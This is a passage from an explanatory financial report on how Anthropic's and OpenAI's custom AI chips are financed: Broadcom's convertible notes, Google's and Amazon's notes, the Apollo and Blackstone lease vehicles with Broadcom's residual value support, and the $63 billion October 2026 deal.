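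Converting the notes would give Broadcom little say over how Anthropic operates. Anthropic keeps a class of shares, Class N, mainly for business partners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that these carry the same economic interests as ordinary Class A shares but generally no votes. Broadcom bought Class N shares alongside the IPO, so any shares from the notes would probably be Class N too. They would generally become voting shares if Broadcom sold them to an unaffiliated buyer. That buyer still could not take control, because the co-founders hold 50.1% of the total voting power through a special share, according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus.

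### Whether Anthropic has issued any notes

Anthropic has probably sold none of the notes so far. It wrote in its prospectus that it expected to sell none before completing the IPO, which implies that it had sold none when it wrote the prospectus.

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its IPO had closed, a day after its shares began trading on Nasdaq. The announcement did not mention the Broadcom notes. Now that the IPO has closed, Anthropic's earlier statement no longer gives any reason to expect the notes to stay unused.

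Deliveries under the April agreement start in 2027, and Anthropic can issue notes only against fees that have fallen due, so large notes in late 2026 would be surprising.

Broadcom's first results that could include a note are those for the quarter from November to January. Its most recent results, published on September 2, cover the quarter that ended on August 2. The next quarter ended around the start of November, before the IPO.

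Anthropic also needs the notes much less than it did in March. It received about $91.6 billion from the IPO and another $26.0 billion from selling Class N shares to Broadcom, Google and five other technology companies. The total, $117.6 billion before fees, is nearly three times the notes' $42 billion limit. Some of this was not new money, because part of Google's purchase counted toward investments it had already promised, according to EconoTimes.

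With that much cash available, Anthropic could choose whether to use the notes. Each $2.1 billion it paid in cash instead would save it about $1.2 billion of interest over five years. But Anthropic has far more than $42 billion of bills ahead, and it can use cash for any of them, whereas it can use the notes only for the rent. It might reasonably use the notes for the rent and spend its cash on the other bills first. Or it might hold the notes in reserve for a year when investors are less willing to provide money.

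### Google's and Amazon's notes

Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic financing that can take the form of convertible notes. These work quite differently from Broadcom's.

Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Zinner lists two kinds of condition, one concerning certain agreements with other computing suppliers and the other setting targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses the revenue targets. Anthropic told investors that it has exceeded such targets in the past. It had drawn none of the money by June 30. The $20 billion was due to shrink by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the IPO. Google did buy shares, so as little as $10 billion may be left.

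Rijo gives a larger figure for Google's funding, $30 billion, which probably includes the roughly $10 billion of preferred shares that Google bought under the same agreement.

Amazon agreed in April to provide up to $15 billion. Anthropic can draw it in $5 billion steps as it reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

Amazon and Google want shares for their money. When Anthropic draws money, the investor is generally left with a note only for the amount that would take its stake over a cap, and that note carries no interest. The agreements set the cap at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, although each company can waive its own.

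This has already happened with Amazon. It holds $6.2 billion of older loans that should have become shares, but converting them would have taken it above 12%. When these loans fall due, Amazon can ask for cash or choose a "set-off", in which it reduces what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. For instance, if Amazon owed Anthropic $1 billion under those agreements, it could keep the money and count $1 billion of the loan as repaid.

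More notes of this kind seem likely if Anthropic draws the rest of the money, because neither Amazon nor Google appears to have much room for more shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their combined stake after the IPO at 28%, while their caps add up to 27%. One of the companies may have waived its cap, or the caps may count shares differently.

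Amazon accepts no interest, while Broadcom charges 9%. Amazon's return comes from the shares it expects to hold, and the note stands in for those shares until it can hold them. At Broadcom's rate, $15 billion would earn about $8.4 billion of interest over five years. Amazon gives that up in exchange for a gain if Anthropic's value rises. Broadcom earns its interest even if Anthropic's shares do not rise, provided that Anthropic can pay, and it also has the right to convert.

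| | Broadcom | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $42 billion | $20 billion, less up to $10 billion for shares bought at the IPO | $15 billion |
| What Anthropic gets | Rent settled without cash | Cash | Cash |
| When it can draw | When lease fees fall due | On request until December 2030, if it meets the conditions | In $5 billion steps, as it reaches capacity milestones |
| Interest | 9%, or 13% in a Breach Period | None on notes | None on notes |
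| Limit on ownership | – | 14.99% | 12% |
| Source | Rijo; KSL | Zinner | Zinner |

The conditions matter most in a bad year. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of the targets, Google could withhold its money, and if Anthropic added computing capacity more slowly, Amazon's money would arrive later. Based on the reported terms, neither event alone would stop Anthropic from paying rent with Broadcom's notes. In a mild downturn, Broadcom's expensive credit could therefore be easier to draw than the cheaper money from Google and Amazon.

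### Compared with a bank loan

A company that borrows from a bank gets cash and usually pays interest in cash over the life of the loan. If Anthropic borrowed $2.1 billion from a bank for five years at 9%, it would pay $189 million a year in interest and then repay the $2.1 billion, for a total of $3.05 billion. With a Broadcom note, it would pay nothing for five years and then owe $3.28 billion. The extra $230 million or so is the cost of postponing the interest as well as the rent.

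The bank's risk would also stay the same size, because the borrower would never owe much more than $2.1 billion, whereas Broadcom's risk grows every quarter. If Anthropic failed at the end of the fifth year in the earlier example, Broadcom would have a claim for $52.3 billion, consisting of $42 billion in unpaid rent and $10.3 billion in uncollected interest.

A bank normally earns only interest on a loan, even if the borrower does well. Lenders who can convert their loans into shares usually accept a lower rate because they could share in the borrower's success. Broadcom's notes are convertible and still pay 9%, so they look expensive for Anthropic. The rate may be high because the conversion terms are not very generous to Broadcom, or because Broadcom saw a real risk in lending so much to a young company that had not yet listed its shares. The companies may also have set the rate high on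 purpose, so that Anthropic would use the notes only when it could not easily raise money elsewhere.

Anthropic agreed to that rate in March, two months before private investors valued it at $965 billion and eight months before the IPO. It could probably borrow on better terms now. The agreement does not require it to wait for a crisis before seeking another lender, and it could use a cheaper loan to pay the same rent in cash.

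## How a vehicle buys the chips and Broadcom supports its debt

Outside lenders already finance some of Anthropic's TPUs at interest rates well below 9%. In June 2026 they committed about $35 billion to a special-purpose vehicle that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. They charged low interest on most of that money because Broadcom promised to cover their losses, up to a limit, if Anthropic stopped paying and the used chips sold for too little to repay the debt.

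This financing is separate from the $42 billion in convertible notes. Anthropic owes this rent to the vehicle, which would have little use for a promise to pay later because it needs cash to repay its own lenders.

### Why Broadcom brought in other lenders

Broadcom told shareholders in its June quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), that some of its biggest AI customers want to lease chips instead of buying them, and that some want Broadcom to buy complete racks (cabinets of chips and the equipment that connects them) and lease those. If customers lease, someone else has to pay for the racks upfront. Broadcom had $19.6 billion of cash and $66.7 billion of debt on May 3, so paying for $35 billion of racks alone would have been hard.

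On June 8, Broadcom arranged for Apollo to take on "certain agreements to purchase AI racks" and the related leases with the customer. Based on that wording, Broadcom seems to have set up the purchases and leases before handing them over. The racks probably make up the gigawatt of capacity that Anthropic was due to receive in 2026, since Apollo and its partners described an expansion that Anthropic had already announced, with deployment starting mid-year.

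Hock Tan told investors in June that the vehicle would fund chips for AI developers "who otherwise might have difficulty getting access to our technology", according to Webull.

### From the lenders to the chips and back

The vehicle has three layers of debt and a small amount of equity, which is money from its owner. Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report on the closing, gives the sizes and interest rates.

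| Layer | Amount | Who provided it | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | Banks | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | Insurers and other institutions | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | Investors relying on Anthropic and the chips | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Atlas SP, part of Apollo | None fixed | No |

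If the vehicle runs short of money, it repays the A1 and A2 lenders before the B lenders, and the owner comes last. The owner's equity is just over 2% of the total, so a small loss would wipe it out. In return, the owner of such a vehicle normally keeps whatever the equipment is worth after the lenders are repaid.

Apollo has several roles in the deal. Its funds led the lending, Atlas SP effectively owns the vehicle, and its insurance company, Athene, bought A2 notes. Athene sells retirement products and wants safe, long-term income to match what it owes its customers. About half the debt went to other investors. Apollo (2026) called the deal the largest private financing ever.

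The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Paying in stages protects the lenders because it keeps the vehicle's debt roughly in line with the equipment they could claim if Anthropic defaulted.

Anthropic's rent has to cover the vehicle's debt payments and leave something for the owner. Suppose the vehicle borrowed the full $34.5 billion at once and repaid it in equal quarterly instalments over the five-year lease. It would pay about $2.0 billion a quarter, or $40 billion in total, including $5.7 billion in interest. These figures assume a 5% rate on the A1 notes, but the actual rate depends on Treasury yields. The actual payments will start lower because the racks arrive gradually.

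The data centres are financed separately. Five other project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them for Fluidstack, which will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic. Together the sites will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. According to Epoch AI, Google protects those lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Anthropic's first large group of leased TPUs therefore depends on close to $50 billion of other companies' borrowing.

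### What Broadcom has promised

Residual value is what leased equipment is still worth after some use. Broadcom's support for it protects only the A1 and A2 lenders.

The support comes into play after Anthropic has failed to pay rent for a set period. The vehicle then sells the racks and uses the proceeds to repay its lenders. If the proceeds leave the A1 and A2 lenders short, Broadcom pays them the whole shortfall, as Communications Today explains:

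Broadcom's payment = A1 and A2 debt still outstanding − proceeds from the racks

If Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for less than the remaining A1 and A2 debt, Broadcom pays the difference. With the equal instalments assumed above, about $19 billion of that debt would remain after two years. Broadcom would then owe about $7 billion if the racks sold for $12 billion, and nothing if they sold for $19 billion or more.

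Broadcom also starts with a cushion, because the B lenders and the owner provide $5.3 billion of the $35.3 billion and lose their money before Broadcom pays anything. If all the money went on racks and they were sold on the first day, Broadcom would owe nothing unless they sold for at least 15% less than they cost. Later, the size of the cushion depends on whether Anthropic's rent pays down the debt faster than the chips lose value.

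Nobody outside the deal can say how that race will go because, as capefearadvisors points out, none of the companies' filings gives a resale value for the chips. The chips may also have few buyers. Broadcom warns shareholders that it may be unable to resell some of its products to other customers because it makes them to order.

According to its quarterly report, Broadcom can take over Anthropic's lease instead of letting the vehicle sell the racks into a weak market. It would then presumably pay the rent itself, and might use the racks or find another tenant. If it paid the full rent, the B lenders would probably get their money too, although Broadcom had promised them nothing.

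### How this differs from guaranteeing the rent or making a loan

A rent guarantor pays each instalment the tenant misses, whatever the equipment is worth. The money would pass through the vehicle to everyone with a claim on the vehicle, including the B lenders and the owner. Residual value support covers only the A1 and A2 lenders, and only for what they are still owed after the racks have brought in some money.

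Published descriptions don't make this difference clear. Broadcom calls its promise a backstop "for the customer's lease obligations", while The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* describes an agreement to cover interest payments. The size of Broadcom's promise fits Bloomberg's account better. A guarantee of all the rent would come to $40 billion or more on the estimate above, but Broadcom says it could owe at most $29 billion, which is close to the total of the A1 and A2 notes. The difference could still be small in practice, because Broadcom would pay rent if it took over the lease.

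Broadcom's support for the vehicle's debt also differs from a loan to Anthropic. The vehicle pays for the racks as they arrive, and Broadcom pays nothing unless Anthropic defaults. With the convertible notes, Broadcom goes without cash from the first note onward. But if Anthropic couldn't pay any of its creditors, Broadcom would be holding unpaid notes while the vehicle's lenders sought payment from it.

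Meta had already made a similar promise to protect the value of its own Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, in a deal that Morgan Stanley also arranged. Broadcom, however, is supporting the value of equipment that ages faster than a data centre and that another company will use.

Google's support for Anthropic's data centres is closer to a rent guarantee. At Lake Mariner in New York, one of the five sites, Google can pay Fluidstack's missed rent and take over its lease, or make a payment that goes toward the project's debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. Broadcom mentions no similar compensation in the note on its own promise, so its reward is presumably the chip sales.

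### Whether Broadcom supports $29 billion, $30 billion or $31 billion

Broadcom could owe at most $29 billion, according to its quarterly report, so that is the figure to use for its exposure. The other two figures are the amounts of debt Broadcom supports at different dates.

The $31 billion figure dates from late May, when Apollo and Blackstone were still looking for investors. The Next Web (2026) reported then that Broadcom would support roughly that much senior debt, and Semafor put the unsupported notes at $4.6 billion. The sum, $35.6 billion, matches the total of about $36 billion in Reuters' *Apollo, Blackstone work on $36 billion debt deal for Anthropic* (2026). The deal shrank slightly before it closed, to $30 billion of supported and $4.5 billion of unsupported debt.

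Timing probably explains why Broadcom's maximum is $1 billion below the supported debt. Broadcom's exposure grows as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays rent. By the time the last racks arrive, Anthropic should have been paying for the first ones for about a year, and the vehicle will have repaid some of its early borrowing. With 16 equal monthly stages and level repayments over five years, the supported debt would peak at around $27 billion. If the vehicle repaid its debt more slowly at first, a peak of $29 billion would be plausible.

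Broadcom would owe the full $29 billion only if Anthropic defaulted near the peak and the racks brought in nothing. US accounting rules require a company to state the most it could pay under a guarantee before subtracting anything it might recover, according to capefearadvisors. Broadcom's likely loss in a default is smaller, but how much smaller depends on the racks' resale value, which is unknown.

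### What Broadcom's support is worth

Investors wanted 8.5% to lend without Broadcom's support but accepted 5.75% on the A2 notes, which have that support. The difference of 2.75 percentage points is $660 million a year on $24 billion. If the A2 notes were repaid in level payments over five years, the saving on them would be about $1.9 billion. Including the A1 notes, at the assumed 5%, would raise the saving to $2.5 billion.

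Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point difference between the B and A2 rates as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise. The A2 lenders are also paid before the B lenders, and would probably have accepted less than 8.5% for that reason alone. *Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip-Lease Debt in 60 Days* (Park, 2026) incorrectly treats the difference as an exact measure of the promise's value.

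The B lenders may have earned slightly more than 8.5%. The Paypers reports that they paid 98 or 99 cents per dollar of notes, depending on how much they bought, while Communications Today says they paid full price. At 98 cents, a five-year note that repaid all its principal at the end would return about 9% a year, and the gap would be roughly 3.25 points.

A bigger problem with the upper limit is that it is based on only the $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's support. Financing the whole deal that way would have required nearly eight times as much, and the vehicle might not have been able to borrow it at 8.5% or at any rate Anthropic would have accepted. Broadcom's promise probably made a deal of this size possible, and the difference between two interest rates doesn't measure that benefit.

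Some lenders turned down even the B notes, the small part of the debt that Broadcom does not support. Anthropic had not given them the detailed look at its finances that borrowers normally provide, according to people who spoke to Semafor. It had just submitted its draft prospectus confidentially, and the lenders had to decide before it became public. The B notes still found buyers, but the lack of information helps explain why the supported notes were so much easier to sell in large amounts. An A2 buyer could rely on Broadcom, which publishes its accounts every quarter.

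The rent, which the companies have not published, determines who gets the saving from the cheaper debt. If the vehicle charges Anthropic only enough to cover its costs and a modest return, Anthropic gets most of it. Broadcom benefits whatever the rent is, because the vehicle can buy racks that Anthropic might otherwise have had to order later or in smaller numbers.

### The plan for more than 20 gigawatts

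The June vehicle was the first deal under the AI XPV Platform, which Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone set up for a series of similar financings. They want the platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom's XPUs and networking equipment through 2028, for AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, repeated the target on the September earnings call, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

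At the June price of about $35 billion for a little over one gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost almost $700 billion. The two labs had announced orders for 14.5 gigawatts, with 4.5 gigawatts of TPUs for Anthropic and ten gigawatts in OpenAI's plan with Broadcom, so reaching the target of 20 would take larger orders from them or orders from other labs.

Thuener said on the same call that Broadcom was helping the two labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and the large upfront investments they have to make. Tan said that Broadcom was considering residual value guarantees for both, SiliconANGLE reports. Broadcom would find it much harder to support the debt for 20 gigawatts of chips than for one. If it supported the same share of every deal as in June, its promises would total about $580 billion. It would never owe that much at one time, because the early vehicles would be repaying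 their debt while later ones borrowed, and nobody has said that every deal will need as much support.

### The "$71 billion in 60 days"

Reports in August that vehicles for Anthropic had taken on $71 billion in 60 days appear to count the same financing twice. The $36 billion reported in May and the $35 billion announced in June are one financing, and they add up to $71 billion.

But the $36 billion in that total is a separate financing. Bloomberg reported on August 4 that Blackstone had begun approaching investors about raising at least $36 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *Blackstone to Lead $36 Billion Financing Deal* (2026). SentiSense's *Blackstone Eyes $36 Billion Debt Package for Anthropic Chip Deal* reports that this would come on top of the June package.

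The $71 billion is therefore the sum of two deals, only one of which had closed. Park writes that Anthropic had "accumulated" the whole amount, but also that the terms of the second deal were still preliminary. The borrower in both deals would also be a vehicle rather than Anthropic, which would owe rent.

Later in August, Broadcom was seeking a larger sum of $60 billion or more, which could have reached $100 billion and would also have benefited other companies, according to The Standard's *Broadcom in talks to raise more than US60 bln in debt*. The $63 billion financing followed in October. Blackstone's $36 billion proposal was probably an early version of that deal, so adding it to the $63 billion would likely count the same money twice.

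## The $63 billion financing of October 2026

The second vehicle plans to borrow almost twice as much as the first, with Broadcom protecting a smaller share of the debt. The share from lenders without that protection rose from about an eighth in June to close to a third in October.

### From the August talks to the announcement

Bloomberg reported in August that Broadcom was talking to lenders about more than $60 billion of debt. The plan had a senior part of $60 billion to $70 billion, which the borrower would repay first, and a junior part of about $30 billion, according to Reuters. A new special-purpose vehicle would borrow the money and buy chips for Anthropic and other companies. According to TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*, Broadcom would support some of the senior debt, but Bloomberg's sources did not say how much, and the money might arrive in stages.

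By October 2 the plan had shrunk to $60 billion. The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg, puts the senior part at $42 billion and the junior part at $18 billion. That $42 billion is money for the vehicle and is separate from the $42 billion limit on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, which the article also describes.

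The lenders announced the final $63 billion deal on October 26. Two people told Reuters that about $43.5 billion of it is senior debt, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*.

| | August talks | October 2 | October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $90 billion to $100 billion, if both parts went ahead | $60 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt | $60 billion to $70 billion | $42 billion | About $43.5 billion |
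| Junior debt | About $30 billion | $18 billion | About $19.5 billion (the remainder) |
| Lenders | Apollo and Blackstone in talks | Banks for the senior part, Blackstone leading the junior part | Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranging the senior part, Blackstone in the junior part |
| Broadcom's support | Part of the senior debt | – | An amount equal to all the senior debt |
| Chips for | Anthropic and others | Anthropic and others | Anthropic |
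| Source | Reuters; TNW | The American Bazaar | Broadcom; KSL |

The total fell by about a third, but senior debt's share hardly changed. It was 67% to 70% in the August plan and 69% in the final one.

One likely reason for the smaller total is that the October deal covers only Anthropic. By then Broadcom was seeking separate financing for OpenAI's chips, so it may have split one large request into two.

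Apollo led the June deal but is missing from the October one. According to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, the Journal reported that Apollo had not finished selling its June debt to other investors. That could explain its absence, but an Apollo spokesperson said the firm had sold all the debt it meant to sell.

### Who lends what

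In June, insurers and other long-term investors bought most of the supported debt. In October, banks committed to provide the senior debt themselves and planned to sell about half of it to investors later. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt, which has the first lien on the chips.

Broadcom's announcement calls Blackstone "the sole provider of the committed portion" of the second-lien debt. The American Bazaar reports that Blackstone is putting in $9 billion of its own money and finding other investors for the rest, which suggests that the committed portion is the $9 billion. If those figures are right, lenders had firmly promised about $52.5 billion by October 26, and the vehicle still needed around $10.5 billion from investors who had not yet signed up. Blackstone may also have given some assurance about the rest, in which case the gap would be smaller.

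The announcement doesn't give the size of either part, and published figures differ. 董 repeats the Journal's figures of about $42 billion and $18 billion, which add up to only $60 billion.

A formula that Broadcom disclosed helps to explain the difference. On October 27 Broadcom filed a Form 8-K, which US companies use to report important events promptly. It filed under Item 2.03, the heading for new debts and for some obligations connected with off-balance-sheet arrangements, as AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) notes. Bloomberg's account of Broadcom's filing that week, relayed by 董, gives the most Broadcom could owe if Anthropic defaulted:

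Broadcom's payment = 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount − proceeds from the racks

If the lease amount starts at $60 billion, 72.5% of it is exactly $43.5 billion, the figure Reuters' sources gave for the senior debt. The other $3 billion of borrowing could cover fees, reserves or interest due before Anthropic starts paying rent, though that is a guess. The match is indirect evidence, but it makes $43.5 billion a better estimate of the supported debt than $42 billion.

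"Lease amount" here probably means the part of the rent that repays the cost of the chips, excluding future interest. Anthropic's total rent over five years will be well above $60 billion, and 72.5% of that total would exceed the senior debt.

The formula gives Broadcom a larger cushion than it had in June. On the first day, the racks could sell for 27.5% less than the lease amount before Broadcom owed anything, compared with about 15% for the first vehicle. Suppose Anthropic paid rent for two years, reducing the lease amount from $60 billion to $38 billion, and then defaulted. Broadcom would be responsible for up to $27.6 billion. If the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $7.6 billion, and the second-lien lenders would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom considers a payment unlikely.

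The junior lenders provide that cushion in return for higher interest. If the second vehicle had the same mix of debt as the first, only about $8 billion of its borrowing would lack Broadcom's support. At June's interest rates, borrowing the additional $11 billion or so without that support adds about $310 million to the first year's interest. The vehicle has to cover this from Anthropic's rent, so Anthropic may be paying for part of the reduction in Broadcom's risk.

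### The weekend before the announcement

Some of the banks nearly withdrew from the financing. According to the Journal, they had considered leaving for weeks because interest rates were rising, the AI market looked riskier, and they thought the loans paid too little for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, negotiated with bank executives over the final weekend. The banks stayed after he agreed to higher interest on the loans and stronger protection against losses.

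Neither 董's article nor Broadcom's announcement gives the new rates. The nearest guide is the June rates, which were 1 percentage point above US Treasuries for banks and 5.75% for institutional investors. The October rates may be higher, but the Journal's account shows only that they are higher than those Broadcom first offered the banks.

An extra quarter of a percentage point on $43.5 billion would cost the vehicle about $110 million in the first year, and about $310 million in total if it repaid the debt in equal instalments over five years. Anthropic would bear the increase if the rent could still change. If the companies had already fixed the rent, the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as a lower price for Broadcom's chips. Tan's part in the talks suggests that Broadcom gave something up, but he could have been negotiating costs that Anthropic would pay.

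It is also unclear what stronger protection the banks got. Broadcom supported part of the senior debt in the August plan and later an amount equal to all of it. That would be a large concession for one weekend, but Broadcom may have offered it earlier. A Wallstreetcn headline from October 6, listed under 董's article, already describes the $42 billion of senior debt as relying on Broadcom's credit.

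The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds to investors after chips have been delivered, in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest. They have promised the vehicle a maximum interest rate. If market rates rise above that maximum before the sale, investors will pay less than full price for the bonds and the banks will lose money.

Suppose the bonds paid 6% and the vehicle repaid them in equal quarterly instalments over five years. If investors wanted 7% by the time of the sale, they would pay about 97.6 cents on the dollar, and the banks would lose roughly $500 million on $21 billion. The banks could keep the loans instead, but that would leave them less room for new loans.

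### How willing lenders are

The banks' hesitation shows that they wanted better terms, but it is weaker evidence that they doubted Anthropic could pay. Threatening to leave is a normal way to negotiate, and the account comes from unnamed people close to the talks. The banks also have other reasons to take part or stay away. For instance, Morgan Stanley was working on Anthropic's IPO, according to TNW, so it had more to gain from the relationship than just the interest on this loan.

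Some banks may have had too many AI loans already. Companies worldwide had raised more than $455 billion in AI-related financing in 2026 by late October, according to Bloomberg's figures in 董. Many banks were still trying to sell loans they had promised earlier, and some had sold loans at a discount to make room for new ones. A bank in that position might turn down even a loan it considered safe.

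Investors also showed signs of resistance. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, even after roughly doubling the yield. But Lambda is a much smaller company than Broadcom, so weak demand for its bonds is a poor guide to demand for debt that Broadcom supports.

Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co., was more worried about concentration. According to The American Bazaar, he told Bloomberg that there is "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" and that the two have to earn enough revenue to support all the financing. He presumably meant Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor who approved of each deal individually could still refuse the next one because so many of the investor's loans already depended on the same two customers.

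Tan was more optimistic, saying in the announcement that the deal "validates that there is capital available" for the growth of AI computing. His claim is reasonable for debt that Broadcom supports, since the banks committed more than $40 billion even in a difficult market.

The junior debt is a better test of confidence in Anthropic because its lenders depend on the rent Anthropic pays and on the value of the chips. Blackstone's $9 billion is twice the total of the unsupported notes in the June deal, which is strong evidence that one very large investor is willing to take the risk. It is harder to tell whether others are willing until they have bought the second half of the junior debt.

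### Whether notes can still pay the rent

Under the agreement Rijo describes, Anthropic can use its notes only to pay rent that it owes Broadcom. If Anthropic owes the rent on the second vehicle's chips to the vehicle rather than to Broadcom, it probably can't pay that rent with notes.

In its announcement, Broadcom describes the financing as part of the capacity agreement it had already announced, but mentions neither the $125.2 billion lease nor the notes. The vehicle could relate to the lease in at least three ways.

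**Broadcom passes part of the lease to the vehicle.** The vehicle would replace Broadcom as lessor for the chips it buys, and Anthropic could use notes only for the other chips. Broadcom did something similar with Apollo in June.

By a rough calculation, repaying $63 billion in equal instalments over five years at June's rates would take about $74 billion. If that came out of the lease's $125.2 billion, Anthropic would still owe Broadcom around $50 billion in rent. It could therefore use the full $42 billion of notes, but they would cover more than 80% of the remaining rent instead of a third of the whole lease. If Broadcom then moved the remaining chips into a third vehicle, little or no rent would be left for the notes to cover.

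Broadcom could lease the chips from the vehicle and sublease them to Anthropic. Anthropic would still owe its fees to Broadcom and could pay some of them with notes, but Broadcom would owe the vehicle cash. It would have to supply that cash itself or get it from the financing partner that the note agreement allows. The announcement describes the chips as "to be leased to Anthropic", which fits a direct lease better but doesn't rule this arrangement out.

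The $125.2 billion lease probably includes at least some of the vehicle's chips. If it included none, Anthropic would owe the vehicle's rent on top of the lease, and the notes would work as before. The lease and rent would then total about $199 billion, or $57 billion per gigawatt if they covered the 3.5 gigawatts in the April agreement. The lease alone would come to about $36 billion per gigawatt, which is much closer to the June vehicle's rent of about $40 billion for a little over one gigawatt.

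The first possibility fits the available evidence best. It also fits the amount of equipment involved, because $63 billion at June's price would buy about 1.8 gigawatts of chips, roughly half the amount in the April agreement. This is only a rough check, since chip prices may have changed since June.

The dates may explain why both arrangements exist. The note agreement took effect on March 31, more than two months before the first vehicle. Broadcom may have expected then to lease most of the chips itself and wait for some of its money. A vehicle avoids that wait by paying Broadcom for the chips as they arrive. If so, the vehicles now do part of what the companies designed the notes to do.

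### After the announcement

Broadcom's shares rose 4.2% on October 27, the day after the announcement, according to Fortune figures cited in AiSeek's *Broadcom Arranges $63 Billion Financing for Anthropic Chip Access* (2026). It is hard to know how much of the rise the financing caused. Anthropic had published its prospectus the day before, and influential AI stocks were leading the wider market up. The investment firm D.A. Davidson had also upgraded Broadcom to "buy" and raised its price target from $350 to $400, according to CNBC reporting cited by AiSeek.

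The shares were up 5.2% for the year when Bloomberg reported the August talks, but down nearly 5% before the October rise, which recovered less than half of the decline since then.

The IPO mattered more for the lenders than for the chips. According to an October 6 Wallstreetcn headline, the junior debt could not be sold until after the IPO. This makes sense because some lenders had turned down the unsupported notes in June, having seen too little of Anthropic's finances. By the time the IPO closed on November 20, buyers could read Anthropic's accounts, and the company had raised far more cash than the $63 billion the vehicle was seeking to borrow. Both should make the junior debt easier to sell than it would have been in October.

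The main test for the senior debt is the planned sale of $21 billion of bonds. Bloomberg reported that the banks could still change the sale's size and timing. If the sale goes well, it will mostly show that investors trust Broadcom's promise to support the debt. The banks may also have to compete for buyers with Broadcom's next financing, which is for OpenAI.

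## Broadcom's search for more than $50 billion for OpenAI's chips

OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for ten gigawatts of custom AI chips on October 13, 2025. Broadcom was still trying to raise the money for them a year later.

### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI designs the chips and the systems around them, and Broadcom develops and deploys them. OpenAI (2025) announced that Broadcom would install racks in OpenAI's facilities and partners' data centres, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029.

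The companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but they had signed only a term sheet for deploying the racks. A term sheet summarizes the main terms of a deal and usually comes before a binding contract, so OpenAI had probably not yet placed binding orders for all of the planned ten gigawatts.

OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the deal included no investment or shares, unlike its agreements with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. According to The Information, the companies had not worked out how OpenAI would pay.

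### How the chip differs from a TPU

The companies unveiled the first chip in the plan, Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026. Like a TPU, it is one of Broadcom's custom-built XPUs. TSMC makes it on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica builds the servers.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The chip isn't meant for training new models, while Google's TPU line includes chips for both tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI will still need Nvidia and other suppliers for training.

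The two chips also have different users. Google runs its own models on TPUs and rents the chips to cloud customers, and Anthropic uses them on a large scale. These companies have engineers who know how to get good performance out of them. So far, OpenAI is the only lab known to run its models on Jalapeño.

Other companies' models could in principle run on OpenAI's chip. OpenAI (2026) describes the chip as flexible enough for all large language models, although the company's engineers balanced its computing, memory and networking for OpenAI's own models and products. A new owner would have to adapt its software to an unfamiliar chip and would probably need OpenAI's help.

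### The $18 billion problem

In May 2026 The Information reported that the project had run into financing problems. OpenAI wanted Broadcom to finance the first phase, 1.3 gigawatts of chips that would cost about $18 billion. The report drew on an internal OpenAI memo from April and on people involved in the talks. *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips* (Nayar, 2026) gives the fullest summary of it.

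Broadcom would provide the money only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips. Microsoft would install them in its data centres and rent them back to OpenAI. Microsoft had not signed a firm agreement. One obstacle was that OpenAI wanted data centres designed around its chip, while Microsoft preferred its standard design, which can hold many kinds of equipment.

If 40% of the chips meant 40% of the $18 billion cost, Microsoft would have paid about $7.2 billion, and Broadcom would have depended on OpenAI for only the other $10.8 billion. Microsoft would then have carried the risk that OpenAI stopped paying rent on Microsoft's share of the chips. Kawa wrote in *OpenAI’s massive custom chip deal with Broadcom is reportedly facing financing difficulties* that other buyers might also have satisfied Broadcom.

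Broadcom had already relaxed another condition. It had long insisted that OpenAI match its lending dollar for dollar, which would have meant $9 billion each, but by April it was willing to put in more than OpenAI at the start. This helps explain the Microsoft condition, since Broadcom had given up one protection and wanted to keep another.

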